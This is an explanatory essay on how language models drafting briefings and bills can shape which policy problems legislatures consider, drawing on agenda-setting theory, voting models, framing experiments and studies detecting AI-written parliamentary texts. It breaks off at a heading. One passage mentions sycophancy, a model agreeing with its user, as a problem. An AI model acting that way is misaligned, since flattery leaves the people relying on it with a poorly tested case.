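# How AI systems shape which policy problems democratic bodies frame and consider

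## What is problem framing, and how can it decide a free vote?

Problem framing is the part of policymaking, before any vote, in which people decide whether a situation is a public problem, what causes it, who is responsible for it and what kinds of remedy fit. Ministers, civil servants, parties, campaigners and journalists have always done this work and fought over it. AI systems now do some of it too, by drafting bills and briefings, sorting the comments that citizens send to government, and generating simulated answers to opinion polls. This can change what the votes are about without taking a vote away from anybody. Political scientists worked out how much that matters decades before chatbots were available.

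Suppose, for example, that rents in a city rose 8% in a year while wages rose 3%, and that nobody disputes either figure. Officials can still describe the situation in at least three ways.

| Frame | Cause | Who has to act | A bill that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of homes | Too little building | Planning authorities | Faster permits, money for construction |
| Landlord power | Tenants cannot bargain or easily move | Property owners | A cap on yearly rent increases |
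| Low wages | Pay has fallen behind the cost of living | Employers | A higher minimum wage |

Each row leads to different hearings, different expert witnesses, and often a different parliamentary committee. All three accounts may be true, so a fact-checker would find nothing to correct, which is a large part of why framing is hard to police. A member of parliament who receives only the first account will vote freely on how fast to build, but no one will have offered her a cap on rent increases, which she might have preferred.

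### From noticing a problem to voting on it

A policy agenda is the list of problems that a government or legislature is seriously considering at a given time. It has to be short because legislatures have few sitting days and ministers can only follow so many subjects.

A problem such as rising rents typically reaches a vote in stages. Somebody notices the rise and describes it as a problem with a cause. Officials consult landlords, tenants and builders, advisers write a briefing with two or three options, and drafters turn one option into a bill. Then the chamber debates the bill, perhaps amends it, and votes. Everything before the formal debate is upstream, and most of the choosing happens there. By the time of the vote, the many conceivable responses to high rents have narrowed to one bill or doing nothing.

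Medaglia (2025), in *Better Policymaking in the Age of AI*, uses a textbook version of this sequence with four stages: agenda-setting, policy formulation, implementation and evaluation. The first two are roughly the upstream stages. He warns against taking the order too literally, since stages overlap, run in parallel and repeat, and some policies skip a stage.

The American political scientist John Kingdon, who studied how the US federal government comes to take up a subject, developed this idea of disorder further. He described three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, people argue over which conditions deserve attention and how to define them. In the policy stream, specialists develop solutions, whether or not anyone has asked for them. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and the balance between parties. Big changes to the agenda happen when the three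 streams meet, during a brief opportunity that Kingdon called a policy window.

On this account, the solution may well be older than the problem. Suppose a think tank has had an unused rent-cap bill for six years. Rents jump in March, with an election due in June, and the think tank releases the bill along with a description of the housing market that supports it. Kingdon calls people who join the streams in this way policy entrepreneurs, and they benefit from having a finished text ready at the right time. A tool that writes a presentable bill in an afternoon is therefore most useful when a policy window has just opened and nobody has time to write a second bill.

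### Problems that never reach the agenda

E. E. Schattschneider, an American political scientist of the generation before Kingdon, saw the struggle over which subjects get attention as central to politics. According to the handbook chapter *E. E. Schattschneider*, the main contribution of his 1960 book *The Semi-Sovereign People* was the idea of agenda-setting as the "conflict of conflicts". Before two sides can fight about rent control, the issue has to win attention over all the competing disputes. He also considered whether a dispute stays private or becomes public. A tenant who argues privately with her landlord about a rent increase will probably lose. If she gets four thousand other tenants to join her, the dispute becomes a political issue and the odds change.

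In his most quoted line, from a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, Schattschneider called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". He reasoned that political opponents, unlike college debaters, do not agree in advance on what the issue is. Landlords and tenants, for example, disagree about whether to cap rents, but they first disagree about whether the issue is rent caps or building more housing.

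In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) examined issues that never become open disputes. They criticized researchers who tried to learn who ran a town by studying the decisions it had made and who got their way. That method misses what they called nondecision-making, the practice of confining actual decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. For example, it would capture a council's decision to reject a rent cap after debate, but miss tenants' complaints that never reached the council's agenda.

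Their example comes from a study of a small American town, called Springdale in the study. The school administrators there had real grievances. They also knew that rural values dominated the town, that it settled everything by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professionals like them. So they kept quiet, although nobody had overruled or threatened them.

Bachrach and Baratz argued that researchers can study a nondecision, even though it is a non-event, by observing the grievance and the values and procedures that suppress it. They called these values and procedures the "mobilization of bias", a phrase borrowed from Schattschneider. Their approach works for Springdale, where two sociologists had spent a long time listening to people, but it works less well where nobody has recorded the grievance. A later and harsher critique, *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), argues that the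 concept fails to distinguish silences that somebody has covertly arranged from silences that come from the general bias of a system, and that it offers little help with empirical work. This distinction matters for AI, because a machine-written briefing can leave out a remedy without anyone having arranged the omission.

### Take it or leave it

Schattschneider asserted that control over the alternatives is power, and economists later calculated how much power it gives. The standard calculation is the setter model of Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. An agenda setter decides which options go to a vote, and in what order. Romer and Rosenthal had in mind an official such as an American school superintendent, who proposes a budget that local residents can accept or reject. If they reject it, a fallback fixed by law applies,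 such as last year's budget or no budget at all. The superintendent thinks schools are important and wants the largest budget that will pass.

To illustrate the model, suppose a parliament must decide how much to spend on building homes. The median member wants to spend 100 million, and as many members want more as want less. Given two amounts, each member prefers whichever is closer to their own ideal. If the bill fails, spending stays at 60 million. The housing minister wants to spend as much as possible and alone decides what amount to put to the vote.

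She proposes 139. For the median member that is 39 too much, while the fallback is 40 too little, so he votes yes. So does everybody who wants more than he does, and the bill passes. At 141 he would vote no and the bill would fail. (At exactly 140 he is indifferent, and Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes.) In general, if the median member wants *m* and the fallback is some smaller amount *q*, the setter can get anything up to

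2*m* − *q*,

which is the mirror image of the fallback on the far side of what the median member wants. Raise the fallback to 90 and the ceiling drops to 110. With a fallback of zero it is 200, twice what the median member wanted. Once the fallback reaches 100, no increase will pass at all.

No one in this example lies or pressures anyone, and the members know exactly what they are voting on. The minister gains because members cannot vote for 100, and she gains more the worse the fallback is. Romer and Rosenthal prove this second point without the assumption about distances. It is enough that each voter has one favourite level of spending and likes other levels less the further they are from it in either direction. Then, as long as the fallback is below what the median voter wants, lowering it never reduces the budget that passes and may raise it.

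Their paper draws some odd conclusions from this. One concerns a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. By ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, the right size for the new bridge, provided it is worth building, does not depend on the state of the old one. In the model, the more decrepit the old bridge, the more expensive the replacement that voters will approve. If the old one is bad enough, they approve a bridge so expensive that every voter would have preferred something cheaper. Another conclusion concerns zero-base budgeting, a reform then before the US Congress, under which programmes would have to justify their spending from nothing every few years. Its supporters wanted to save money, but Romer and Rosenthal pointed out that an agency seeking a bigger budget would welcome a fallback of zero, at least if nobody dared to let its programme lapse.

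Romer and Rosenthal also proposed a test using Oregon school districts, where the fallback depended on a base figure from 1916 that grew by 6% a year. Many districts had a low base, often zero. If the model is right, these districts should spend more than those with a higher base, other things being equal. If the median voter simply gets what he wants, the base should make no difference. They were still working on the statistics in 1978, so the paper contains a prediction but no result.

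Framing can affect a vote by changing what members believe the fallback is, meaning what happens if the bill fails. Romer and Rosenthal assume that voters know the fallback, but members of a real parliament often learn it from a briefing. For example, they may not know whether money for a housing programme would stop if the programme lapsed or continue at last year's level. Suppose the true fallback is 90 million and the briefing leads members to believe it is 60 million. A bill for 139 million now passes, whereas with an accurate briefing the limit was about 110 million. One wrong or lopsided sentence about the fallback can get the minister about 30 million more, even if someone else wrote it.

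### The order of the votes

Even if the minister's monopoly is removed and all three rent bills reach the floor, the order in which they come up can still decide the outcome.

Suppose three members, or three parties of equal size, are choosing between building, a rent cap and a wage rise. The first ranks them in that order. The second ranks the cap first, then wages, then building. The third ranks wages first, then building, then the cap. In votes between two options at a time, building beats the cap, the cap beats wages, and wages beat building, each by two to one. Whichever option wins, a majority would have preferred another. Political scientists call this a voting cycle.

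Parliaments usually choose among three options by voting between two of them and then between the winner and the third. If everyone votes for the option they prefer in each round, the results are as follows.

| First vote | Survivor | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building against cap | Building | Building against wages | Wages |
| Cap against wages | Cap | Cap against building | Building |
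| Wages against building | Wages | Wages against cap | Cap |

The option that enters last wins every time, and whoever writes the order paper has picked the law.

Members who think ahead will not always vote for the option they like best. In the first row, the member who likes building best can see that building would lose to wages in the second round. He likes wages least, so he votes for the cap in the first round, and the cap survives and then beats wages. Foresight changes the result, but each order still has a different winner, since the same reasoning leads to wages and building in the other two rows.

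Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) generalised the point in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*. In their model, the agenda setter makes one proposal after another, each against whatever has survived so far, and cannot commit in advance to what she will propose next. Even though the voters are as far-sighted as voters can be, she gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the initial policy. This result is stronger than Romer and Rosenthal's, whose setter can make only one proposal and must accept the fallback if it fails. It depends on a condition about preferences that Ali and colleagues call manipulability, which holds when policies can differ in many ways, for instance when the question is how to share out money.

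If the only question is how much to spend, and every member has one favourite amount, a majority will prefer the median favourite to any other amount, so there is no cycle and the order of votes does not affect the result. Cycles become possible once members also care about who pays and who is to blame. An official who frames high rents purely as a question of how much to build reduces the dispute to a single scale. This makes a stable majority more likely, but it leaves out whatever does not fit on that scale.

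Agenda control has a legitimate use. When majority preferences form a cycle, somebody has to fix the order of votes, or the chamber will keep voting without reaching a decision. Romer and Rosenthal acknowledge that a controlled agenda always produces a decision, which open majority voting sometimes fails to do.

### The same outcome in other words

In both of these models, people know what they want, and only the options change. Psychologists have shown that rewording the same options can also change which ones people want.

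Tversky and Kahneman (1981) published the classic demonstration in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They gave short questionnaires to students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia. In one, 152 students imagined that the United States was preparing for a disease that would kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes. The first would save 200 people. The second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. 72% of the students chose the first.

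Another group read the same story with different descriptions of the programmes. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. If 200 of 600 people survive, 400 die, so the programmes had not changed. This time 22% chose the programme with the certain outcome.

The usual explanation is that losses weigh more heavily than gains of the same size. FORRT's *Framing Effect*, a teaching text, gives the example that losing 20 euros is more unpleasant than finding 20 euros is pleasant. People take a certain gain over a gamble but will gamble to avoid a certain loss, so they favor the certain option when outcomes are described as lives saved and the gamble when they are described as deaths. The experiment may not isolate this effect cleanly, because the sentence about 200 people saved does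 not mention the other 400, and a reader might take it to mean at least 200. Even so, a swing of 50 percentage points is very large for a change in wording that a press officer would consider routine.

In the rent debate, a briefing could likewise say that a relief scheme for 6,000 households in arrears "keeps 2,000 families in their homes" or that it "lets 4,000 families be evicted". Members who read the first version will probably lean towards the safe scheme, while those who read the second may prefer a riskier one.

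### Amendments and rival frames

All of these results come from simplified settings, and real legislatures have defences that the models leave out.

The main one is the amendment. In the housing budget example, the fallback is 60 and the minister proposes 139. If any member may move to replace 139 with 100, the median member and everyone who wants less will vote for the change. Then 100 beats 60, so the median member gets exactly what he wanted and the minister loses the advantage. Romer and Rosenthal attribute the setter's power to barriers to entry, meaning that nobody else can put an alternative on the ballot. They noted that legislatures give members more scope than referendums do to form coalitions, trade votes and generate new options. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, wrote that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics.

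Members cannot always amend a bill when they need to. Joseph Cannon, Speaker of the US House of Representatives from 1903 to 1911, declined to recognise members who wanted to offer amendments. In Italy in 1995, members of the lower house proposed more than 150 changes to a budget, but the prime minister made the budget a matter of confidence, and it passed without them. It is also easier to correct a number by amendment than to correct a frame. A member can change 139 to 100 in a construction bill, but in many parliaments she cannot turn the bill into a wage bill, because amendments have to stay on the subject that someone chose earlier in the process.

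Observers can also easily overestimate an agenda setter's power. Bachrach and Baratz describe a president who sends Congress only the bills he expects it to like. All of them pass, but this isn't evidence of his power over Congress, since he may be adapting to what it wants. Similarly, a ministry whose housing bills always pass could be skilled at setting the agenda, or too timid to propose bills that might fail.

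Framing effects tend to weaken when people hear competing frames. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem about an imaginary disease, anyone who reads "200 saved" and "400 die" side by side can work out that they describe the same outcome. But their students each read only one version, alone, and nobody argued with them. In politics, an opponent normally offers another frame. Competition between frames doesn't help, though, if the rival frame is weak or arrives after the vote, or if both sides took their description of the problem from the same source.

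### Where a language model comes in

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that writes, summarises and answers questions. Because it works from statistical patterns in that text rather than fixed rules, it has an inherent tendency to state falsehoods fluently, as Medaglia notes. Such a system can enter the sequence wherever somebody upstream needs a document. It will describe the problem if asked for a page on rising rents, and the description will include a cause. If asked what could be done, it lists options, and most readers will choose from the list. It can also describe what happens if the bill fails, which is the fallback on which the setter's ceiling depends. Medaglia lists similar uses. At the agenda-setting stage, AI can analyse what citizens submit. When officials formulate the policy, it can simulate the policy's effects and research and draft legal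 text.

An AI system can shape a vote in this way without having aims of its own. Romer and Rosenthal's setter has an aim and knows what the voters want, which is how she arrives at 139. A language model with no goal can still leave the rent cap off a list of options because the texts it learned from were mostly about building, or because the adviser used the word "shortage" in the question. The committee then discusses the remaining options, and the cap becomes a nondecision. Bachrach and Baratz recognized that people can also do this unintentionally when they wrote that the leaders of Springdale kept the schoolmen quiet "even if indirectly and unconsciously".

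The lack of an aim limits the damage in one respect. A system that is not trying to get a bigger budget will not search for the highest figure that passes, and its mistakes about the fallback may hurt the minister's case as easily as help it. Over many bills, such mistakes would partly cancel out if they were random, but not if the system consistently stressed some causes or remedies over others. Researchers can measure whether language models have such tendencies. A minister can also exploit a mistake even when the system has no aim. If she notices that the standard briefing makes the fallback look worse than it is, she can leave the briefing uncorrected and propose a higher figure.

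AI might also weaken agenda setters. Romer and Rosenthal thought that people who want lower spending had every reason to challenge the setter, but that the cost of organising and barriers to entry often stopped them. They left open whether competition for the setter's position would restore the outcome the median voter wants. A backbencher or a tenants' union that can produce a competent rival bill in a day has overcome one of those barriers, though someone with the right to put the bill on the order paper must still do so. And if the ministry, the backbencher and the union have all asked the same model the same question, their three bills may share a single explanation of why rents are high. How much that matters depends on the other obstacles a draft faces before it becomes law: competition to get problems noticed, opponents with a motive to find the gaps, and the time a bill takes to pass.

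## What keeps the choice of policy problems in democratic hands?

Civil servants and specialist drafters write most bills, often from an idea that a lobby group or think tank supplied, and few members of parliament read every clause before they vote. It is therefore fairer to judge policymaking with AI by democratic authorship than to compare it with an imaginary past in which the people drafted their own laws. Democratic authorship means the degree to which citizens and their representatives originate and can rewrite the problems and options they vote on, rather than merely approve them. This is a descriptive term, not an established doctrine.

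Suppose a housing ministry wants money for construction. Democratic authorship is very limited if members of parliament receive the bill on the morning of the vote and can only say yes or no. It is greater if a committee can question tenants and change the sum. It is greater still if a tenants' petition made the ministry take up rents in the first place and an opposition party can put its own rent cap to a vote. The same civil servants may have written the whole bill in all three cases.

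### Authors and editors

In *Depoliticizing Democracy*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2004) divides popular control according to two mistakes that a government can make. It can overlook a policy that people would support for reasons they share, which he calls a false negative. Or it can adopt a policy that those reasons do not support, because the policy serves only the interests of a majority or of well-connected insiders. He calls this a false positive.

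Elections are the main protection against false negatives. Candidates who want votes have a motive to look for popular proposals, and voters can punish them for dropping those proposals later. This gives voters authorial control, although they exercise it through representatives. To protect against false positives, citizens must be able to challenge a decision before a court, tribunal or ombudsman, with some prospect that the government will have to amend or withdraw it. This gives them editorial control. Pettit compares them to newspaper editors, who do not write the articles but can send them back.

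Pettit argues that people control laws in the same ways that an editor influences articles. An editor sometimes rejects a piece or has it rewritten, but more often the writer expects an objection and tones the piece down beforehand. The editor also shares responsibility for an article she leaves alone, since she could have stopped it. On Pettit's account, people control a law if the government would have acted differently had their views been different, whether or not anybody protested.

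That condition is hard to meet. An editor who can't tell what an article leaves out does not control the omission by publishing the article. If a briefing on rents omits rent caps and no member notices, the members have not decided against rent caps. Editorial control is also better at removing a bad proposal than at supplying a missing one, so correcting a frame that excludes a remedy falls mostly to authorial control. For that, Pettit relies on electoral competition, which he concedes is routinely distorted by campaign finance and lobbying.

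*Freedom and political form*, a critique of Pettit's theory, argues that it leaves out "the people" as an actor that can transform society. Pettit does reject the idea that a large electorate has a collective will, because he doubts that it can act as a single agent. A lecture handout by Pettit (2024) also advises against "privileging election" over other ways citizens control government. The dispute affects how one judges a loss of authorship, because someone who thinks the people must be able to initiate change will not accept better courts and consultations as compensation for a narrower choice of problems.

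### Getting a problem noticed

In agenda formation, citizens, parties, movements, the press and officials compete to get problems onto the policy agenda. This protects democratic control over which problems are considered, because many people can raise a problem without needing each other's permission. For example, a ministry that would rather talk about construction cannot keep rent caps out of public debate if a newspaper, a tenants' union and a backbencher can each bring them up.

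Some parliaments reserve time for parties outside the government to choose the subject of debate, as the British House of Commons does on opposition days. In April 2009 the Liberal Democrats, then the third-largest party, used one of these days for a motion on Gurkhas, Nepalese soldiers who had served in the British Army. Campaigners had publicly called for all Gurkha veterans to have the right to settle in Britain, but the government wanted to admit only some. The government lost the vote by 267 to 246 and gave way the next month.

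Open competition does not always pick good problems. Pettit gives the example of the 1988 American presidential campaign. As governor of Massachusetts, Michael Dukakis had kept criminal sentences relatively light, and the state's crime figures compared well with those elsewhere. His opponent, George Bush, drew attention to one horrific crime by Willy Horton, a prisoner on temporary release. Bush had a motive to raise a problem that Massachusetts officials would have left alone, and for Pettit the result was a politics of passion in which one vivid case outweighed the statistics.

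A more constant weakness is that wealthy, organised interests gain access more easily. Pettit takes the reason from the economist Mancur Olson. Suppose a rule would save 100,000 tenants 50 euros each and cost 200 landlords 20,000 euros each. The tenants would gain 5 million euros in total and the landlords would lose 4 million. But each landlord has 400 times as much at stake as each tenant, and 200 people are easier to organise than 100,000, so the landlords will probably have a lobbyist even if the tenants don't.

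In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2008) studied how much lobbyists achieve. To avoid relying on famous cases, they sampled organisations from Washington's lobbying register, with more active ones more likely to be chosen, and asked a lobbyist at each which issue they had dealt with most recently. They followed the resulting 98 issues for about four years. These ranged from a major trade deal with China to the rate at which Medicaid reimbursed clinical social workers in nursing facilities. Little happened on most of them. The synopsis of the published book (2009) reports that 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy, and that resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

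This is less reassuring than it sounds. Earlier lobbying has already shaped existing policy, so a rich organisation may only need to defend it, and defending existing policy was one of the best predictors of success. The sample also includes only issues that some organisation was already working on, so it leaves out grievances with no lobbyist behind them, just as a record of town decisions would leave out Bachrach and Baratz's silent school administrators. A review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that the book makes a similar point: money lets an organisation compete without guaranteeing that it wins, and the issues of the poor are missing from the congressional agenda.

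### Opponents with a reason to look

In adversarial correction, errors and omissions are found by people with a motive to look for them, such as an opposition party, rival experts, affected groups or lawyers in court. Someone who wants a bill to fail will look first for its worst clause. A committee hearing brings such people face to face with the bill's drafters, and a court can force the drafters to answer.

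The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to link records from different agencies and identify people who might be committing benefit fraud. It described the problem as undetected fraud. Civil-liberties groups, joined by a trade union federation, sued and described the problem as secret surveillance of poor neighbourhoods. In February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) cites the resistance to SyRI as an example of an organised movement that reopened a public debate about values after the administration had united to defend its position.

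The challengers needed a motive to contest the system, which the officials who ran it had reason to defend. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* notes that bureaucrats often have incentives to defend an existing system even when evidence of harm accumulates. In a related point, Pettit insists that the bodies that hear challenges must be separate from those that made the decision.

Challengers also need independent information, which was the hard part in The Hague because the government would not reveal how SyRI calculated risk. The same problem arises when a ministry's briefing gives the wrong fallback figure for a budget vote. An opposition member can catch the mistake if he has access to an independent budget office. If he has only the briefing, then however much he dislikes the minister, he will argue about the bill while accepting the wrong figure.

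The 98 issues in the lobbying study by Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues typically had two sides, with one defending existing policy, but some had only one side and so no real opponent. Government officials made up about 40% of the advocates the study identified, and most officials whom interviewees named as involved had a preferred outcome. The neutral ones were mainly agency and technical staff, including those at the Congressional Budget Office, whose cost estimates can change a debate.

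### The cost of passing a law

Institutional friction is the time, effort and approvals a proposal needs to become law. A bill may have to pass several readings, a committee stage and a second chamber. Drafting counsel, the lawyers who write the bill, ask the sponsor what each term means, and some proposals are dropped as a result. These steps let people stop mistakes, but they can also stop good bills.

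Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003), in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, studied what friction does to policy over time. They express the basic idea as

*R* = *βS* − *C*,

where *S* is the signal that something has changed in the world, *β* is the benefit from responding to it, *C* is the cost of acting and *R* is the change in policy. With no costs, policy would adjust a little whenever the signal changed. With costs, nothing happens until the benefit exceeds them.

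The equation explains the stillness. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) explains what follows it by comparing governments to the earth's crust. Friction holds two plates in place as they press against each other and pressure builds. When they slip, they move a long way at once. The size of the earthquake depends on the accumulated pressure, so a large one can happen without a sudden push.

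American Social Security followed this pattern. Congress amended the programme substantially in 1939, but by 1940 it covered only 6% of the elderly. Presidents Roosevelt and Truman asked for reform, and advisory commissions recommended it. Members introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone, and expansion would have brought in revenue during the war. Yet Congress made only two minor adjustments before 1950, when it raised benefits by 77%, greatly widened coverage and reduced contributions. Spending grew by 3% in the fiscal year before the reform, then by 25% and 37% in the following two years.

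Jones and colleagues looked for the same pattern in more than 300,000 observations of American elections, markets, news, laws and budgets. They measured kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when most changes are tiny, a few are enormous and moderate ones are scarce. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues later added L-kurtosis, which is less sensitive to a single extreme case, and applied it to the United States, Belgium and Denmark.

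| American data | Kurtosis, Jones and colleagues | L-kurtosis, Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 3 | 0.12 |
| Presidential elections | 5.9 | 0.25 |
| *New York Times* stories | 10.2 | 0.28 |
| House hearings | 29.3 | 0.33 |
| Executive orders | 9.8 | 0.25 |
| Statutes | 23.8 | 0.25 |
| Budget authority | 85.3 | 0.48 |

Every series has more extreme changes than a normal distribution, and budgets, which face the most obstacles, have by far the most. The middle of the table is weaker evidence. Statutes should score higher than hearings, because passing a law is harder than holding a hearing, but they score lower on both measures. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues report that kurtosis rises along the policy process in all three countries. In their American data, however, L-kurtosis averages about 0.26 both for elections and news and for the policy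 process up to the passage of laws, and only budgets stand out. One reason may be that the statute series counts the laws Congress passed on each topic, not how much each one changed.

Slowness also comes from limited attention. *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) derives sudden policy change from the way political systems allocate attention, which makes their responses to information disproportionate. A cabinet dealing with a war may ignore a housing shortage that it would have noticed in a quiet year. For this reason, Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues doubt that any fixed level of a problem such as poverty will reliably trigger a response.

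Friction can block a bad bill, but it can preserve a bad frame just as effectively, because it protects whatever already exists and whoever profits from it. A landlord who likes the current rules needs only one committee to stall, while a tenants' union that wants to change them needs every committee and both chambers to agree. Governments are also slow to end programmes whose original purpose has faded.

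### Why each safeguard needs the others

Slow procedure is useful because it gives opponents time to get the text of a bill, find an expert and organise the people the bill affects. Even motivated opponents can do little against a bill that passes within a day. But if nobody reads the bill, a six-month delay postpones its errors without correcting them.

Opponents also raise problems that the drafters missed, so correcting a proposal can change the agenda. When American transplant authorities set out to replace the rules for allocating donated kidneys, doctors and scientists dominated the early debate. They then had to share it with patients and donor families, who saw the problem differently and disagreed about what was fair. The process took about a decade, much longer than anyone had expected, and ended in a compromise that most participants could accept but few loved. A quick decision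 would probably have settled the question as the specialists first framed it, but the long process left patients waiting for kidneys under the old rules for all of those years.

Because the safeguards depend on one another, damage to one can spread to others. If fewer independent groups raise problems, opponents start with fewer rival accounts of a problem. If opponents have nothing of their own to say, the months between a bill's readings only delay it, and a government can plausibly argue for abolishing the wait.

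### What AI could change

All this suggests the following hypotheses about how language models might affect each safeguard. For each, there is a reasonable case for the opposite.

Agenda formation depends on independent entrants, and a widely used model could replace many sources of framing with one. Suppose five groups are preparing submissions on rents, and each has a 30% chance of overlooking the rent cap. If they work independently, the chance that all five overlook it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If all five copy their options from a single model answer that is just as likely to omit the cap, the chance is 30%. Real groups would fall somewhere in between, because they ask different questions and know different things. Jones and colleagues mention the same danger in a footnote to their statistics, which work only if the streams of information are independent and nobody relies too heavily on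 a single source.

A shared model could also cause sudden shifts in the policy agenda. Walgrave and Vliegenthart, in *Why are policy agendas punctuated*, distinguish friction from cascading, in which people imitate each other until attention rises sharply. Groups that consult the same model could produce what looks like a cascade even though none of them has heard of the others. A minister who receives forty similar submissions might then mistake them for forty independent opinions when they all repeat the same model's answer.

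The content of the shared frame matters too. *The Democratic Ontology Deficit* (2026) claims that a model it tested recognises civic reasoning as a category but by default focuses on separate individuals and their independence. If other models do the same, they may more readily describe high rents as a problem for households to manage than as one an institution is responsible for.

On the other hand, cheaper drafting most helps those who could not afford it before. In the landlord and tenant example, suppose a competent rival bill costs 20,000 euros. The amount one landlord stands to lose would cover it, but 400 tenants would have to give up their entire gain to pay for it. At 50 euros, a single tenant would break even. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue more generally in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* that AI can lower barriers to taking part without substituting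 its judgement for human choice. Their position paper lists training bias, over-reliance and sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user, among the problems to solve. Sycophancy may help keep different groups' frames distinct, since the model would repeat each group's own frame back to it, but it would also leave each group with a poorly tested case. Even with a well-drafted bill, a tenants' union would still need members who turn up at meetings to make politicians listen.

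Adversarial correction could fail if challengers consult the same models as drafters. An opposition adviser who asks a model to check the ministry's bill might get a good list of inconsistencies but no mention of a rent cap, because the model also left it out when the ministry was drafting. She would still have a motive to challenge the bill, but no independent source of information. However, her question is different from the ministry's. "What could we do about the housing shortage?" and "What is wrong with this construction bill?" may lead the same model to different remedies, and the hypothesis depends heavily on how different they are. An opposition with two researchers could also use a model to read a 300-page bill that it would otherwise have skimmed. Ministries that expected such scrutiny might draft more carefully, which would strengthen the anticipatory control that Pettit describes.

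Friction is the most complicated case, because AI affects its components differently. Jones and colleagues distinguish the effort of finding information from the difficulty of reaching agreement and the limits of attention. Language models make it easier to find information and draft text. Until now, a detailed bill was some evidence that somebody cared enough to spend weeks on it, and officials could use that effort as a rough filter. If anyone can produce forty detailed pages in an afternoon, the filter stops working. Officials will then need another way to choose what to read, and may rely on names they already know, which favours established lobbies.

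But most friction in a legislature comes from the need for agreement, and a bill that is easy to draft still needs a majority in every chamber that votes on it. AI might even add to the friction if members have three times as many bills to consider in the same number of hours. If AI made agreement easier, for example by finding compromises faster, that would have some benefit, since delay hurt the people who waited eleven years for Social Security reform. The theory gives a rough way to tell these possibilities apart. If AI mainly makes bills easier to propose, the number of bills should rise much faster than the number of laws, and policy should be at least as jumpy as before. If it makes agreement easier, governments should make more of the moderate changes that are now scarce.

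## How far is AI already used to draft policy, and does it pick the problem?

Most of the evidence about AI in parliaments comes from AI-text detectors, which are classifiers that estimate whether a language model wrote a passage. Their results leave little doubt that legislators in several countries use language models, and that they have done so much more since 2024. The results are much less useful for finding out who decided what a text should be about, which matters more for democratic authorship. That requires looking at particular cases in which politicians or officials have described what they asked a system to do.

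### Swedish motions and British statements

In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) looked for text generated by large language models (LLMs) in 13,565 Swedish parliamentary motions and 4,209 British written statements from 2021 to April 2026. A Swedish motion is a proposal by members of parliament, while a British written statement is normally an announcement by a minister, and nobody votes on it. The paper's tables call both "motions", and the title of the press release, AlphaGalileo's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions*, also uses the word. But the British figures are mostly about what government departments tell Parliament.

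To train a classifier, the researchers needed texts whose origin was certain. They took 1,400 texts in each language from before ChatGPT's release and had Google's Gemini summarise each one. Then, in a new session, a model wrote a full text from each summary alone. Gemini wrote all the Swedish versions, while Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini each wrote half of the English ones.

The classifier gives every common word and pair of words a weight, which is positive if it is more typical of the models and negative if it is more typical of people. It adds up the weights and flags a text if the total is zero or more. "United Kingdom" has a positive weight and "UK" a negative one, but a single phrase rarely decides the result. Changing "United Kingdom" to "UK" in one machine-written passage only lowered its total from 13.6 to 8.8. When the researchers told Gemini to make the passage sound more human,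 the total fell slightly below zero, but the text became much shorter.

On paragraphs it had not seen before, the classifier was right 95.0% of the time in English and 97.2% in Swedish. It wrongly flagged 6.2% of human-written paragraphs in English and 4.3% in Swedish. These error rates are too high to judge a whole document by its individual paragraphs. If the errors are independent, a human-written English statement with ten paragraphs has a 47% chance (1 − 0.938¹⁰) of at least one false flag. Suvanto and colleagues therefore counted only paragraphs whose total was far from zero, where the classifier had been right at least 98% of the time. They also ran a separate test on each whole text. The table gives the share of texts that each test flagged.

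| British statements | Whole text | At least one paragraph | Swedish motions | Whole text | At least one paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.13% | 2.4% | | | |
| 2022 | 0.13% | 3.5% | 2021–22 | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 0.13% | 4.4% | 2022–23 | 0.11% | 1.7% |
| 2024 | 0.29% | 6.1% | 2023–24 | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| 2025 | 0.23% | 8.1% | 2024–25 | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| 2026, to April | 2.1% | 15.5% | 2025–26, to April | 6.5% | 9.4% |

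The paragraph figures can include a statement because of one paragraph out of twelve. The whole-text figures are closer to what most people would mean by a machine-written document, and they are much lower, particularly in Britain. In the latest period, the whole-text test flagged about two-thirds as many Swedish motions as the paragraph test did, but only about one-seventh as many British statements. Perhaps Swedish members tend to have a model write the whole motion, while British officials insert occasional machine-written paragraphs. The gap could also come from the classifiers, since machine-written Swedish may be easier to recognise than machine-written English. Suvanto and colleagues warn against comparing the two countries directly.

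The last British row covers only four months, so the jump from 2025 may be partly due to chance. The Swedish sample excludes motions of fewer than 2,000 characters, about half of the total. The paper is still under review. Even so, the upward trend in both countries is hard to explain without growing use of language models, and none of the texts included a disclosure of such use. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments, recommends that parliaments label AI-assisted documents, but its guidelines are not binding.

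### What false positives do to a count

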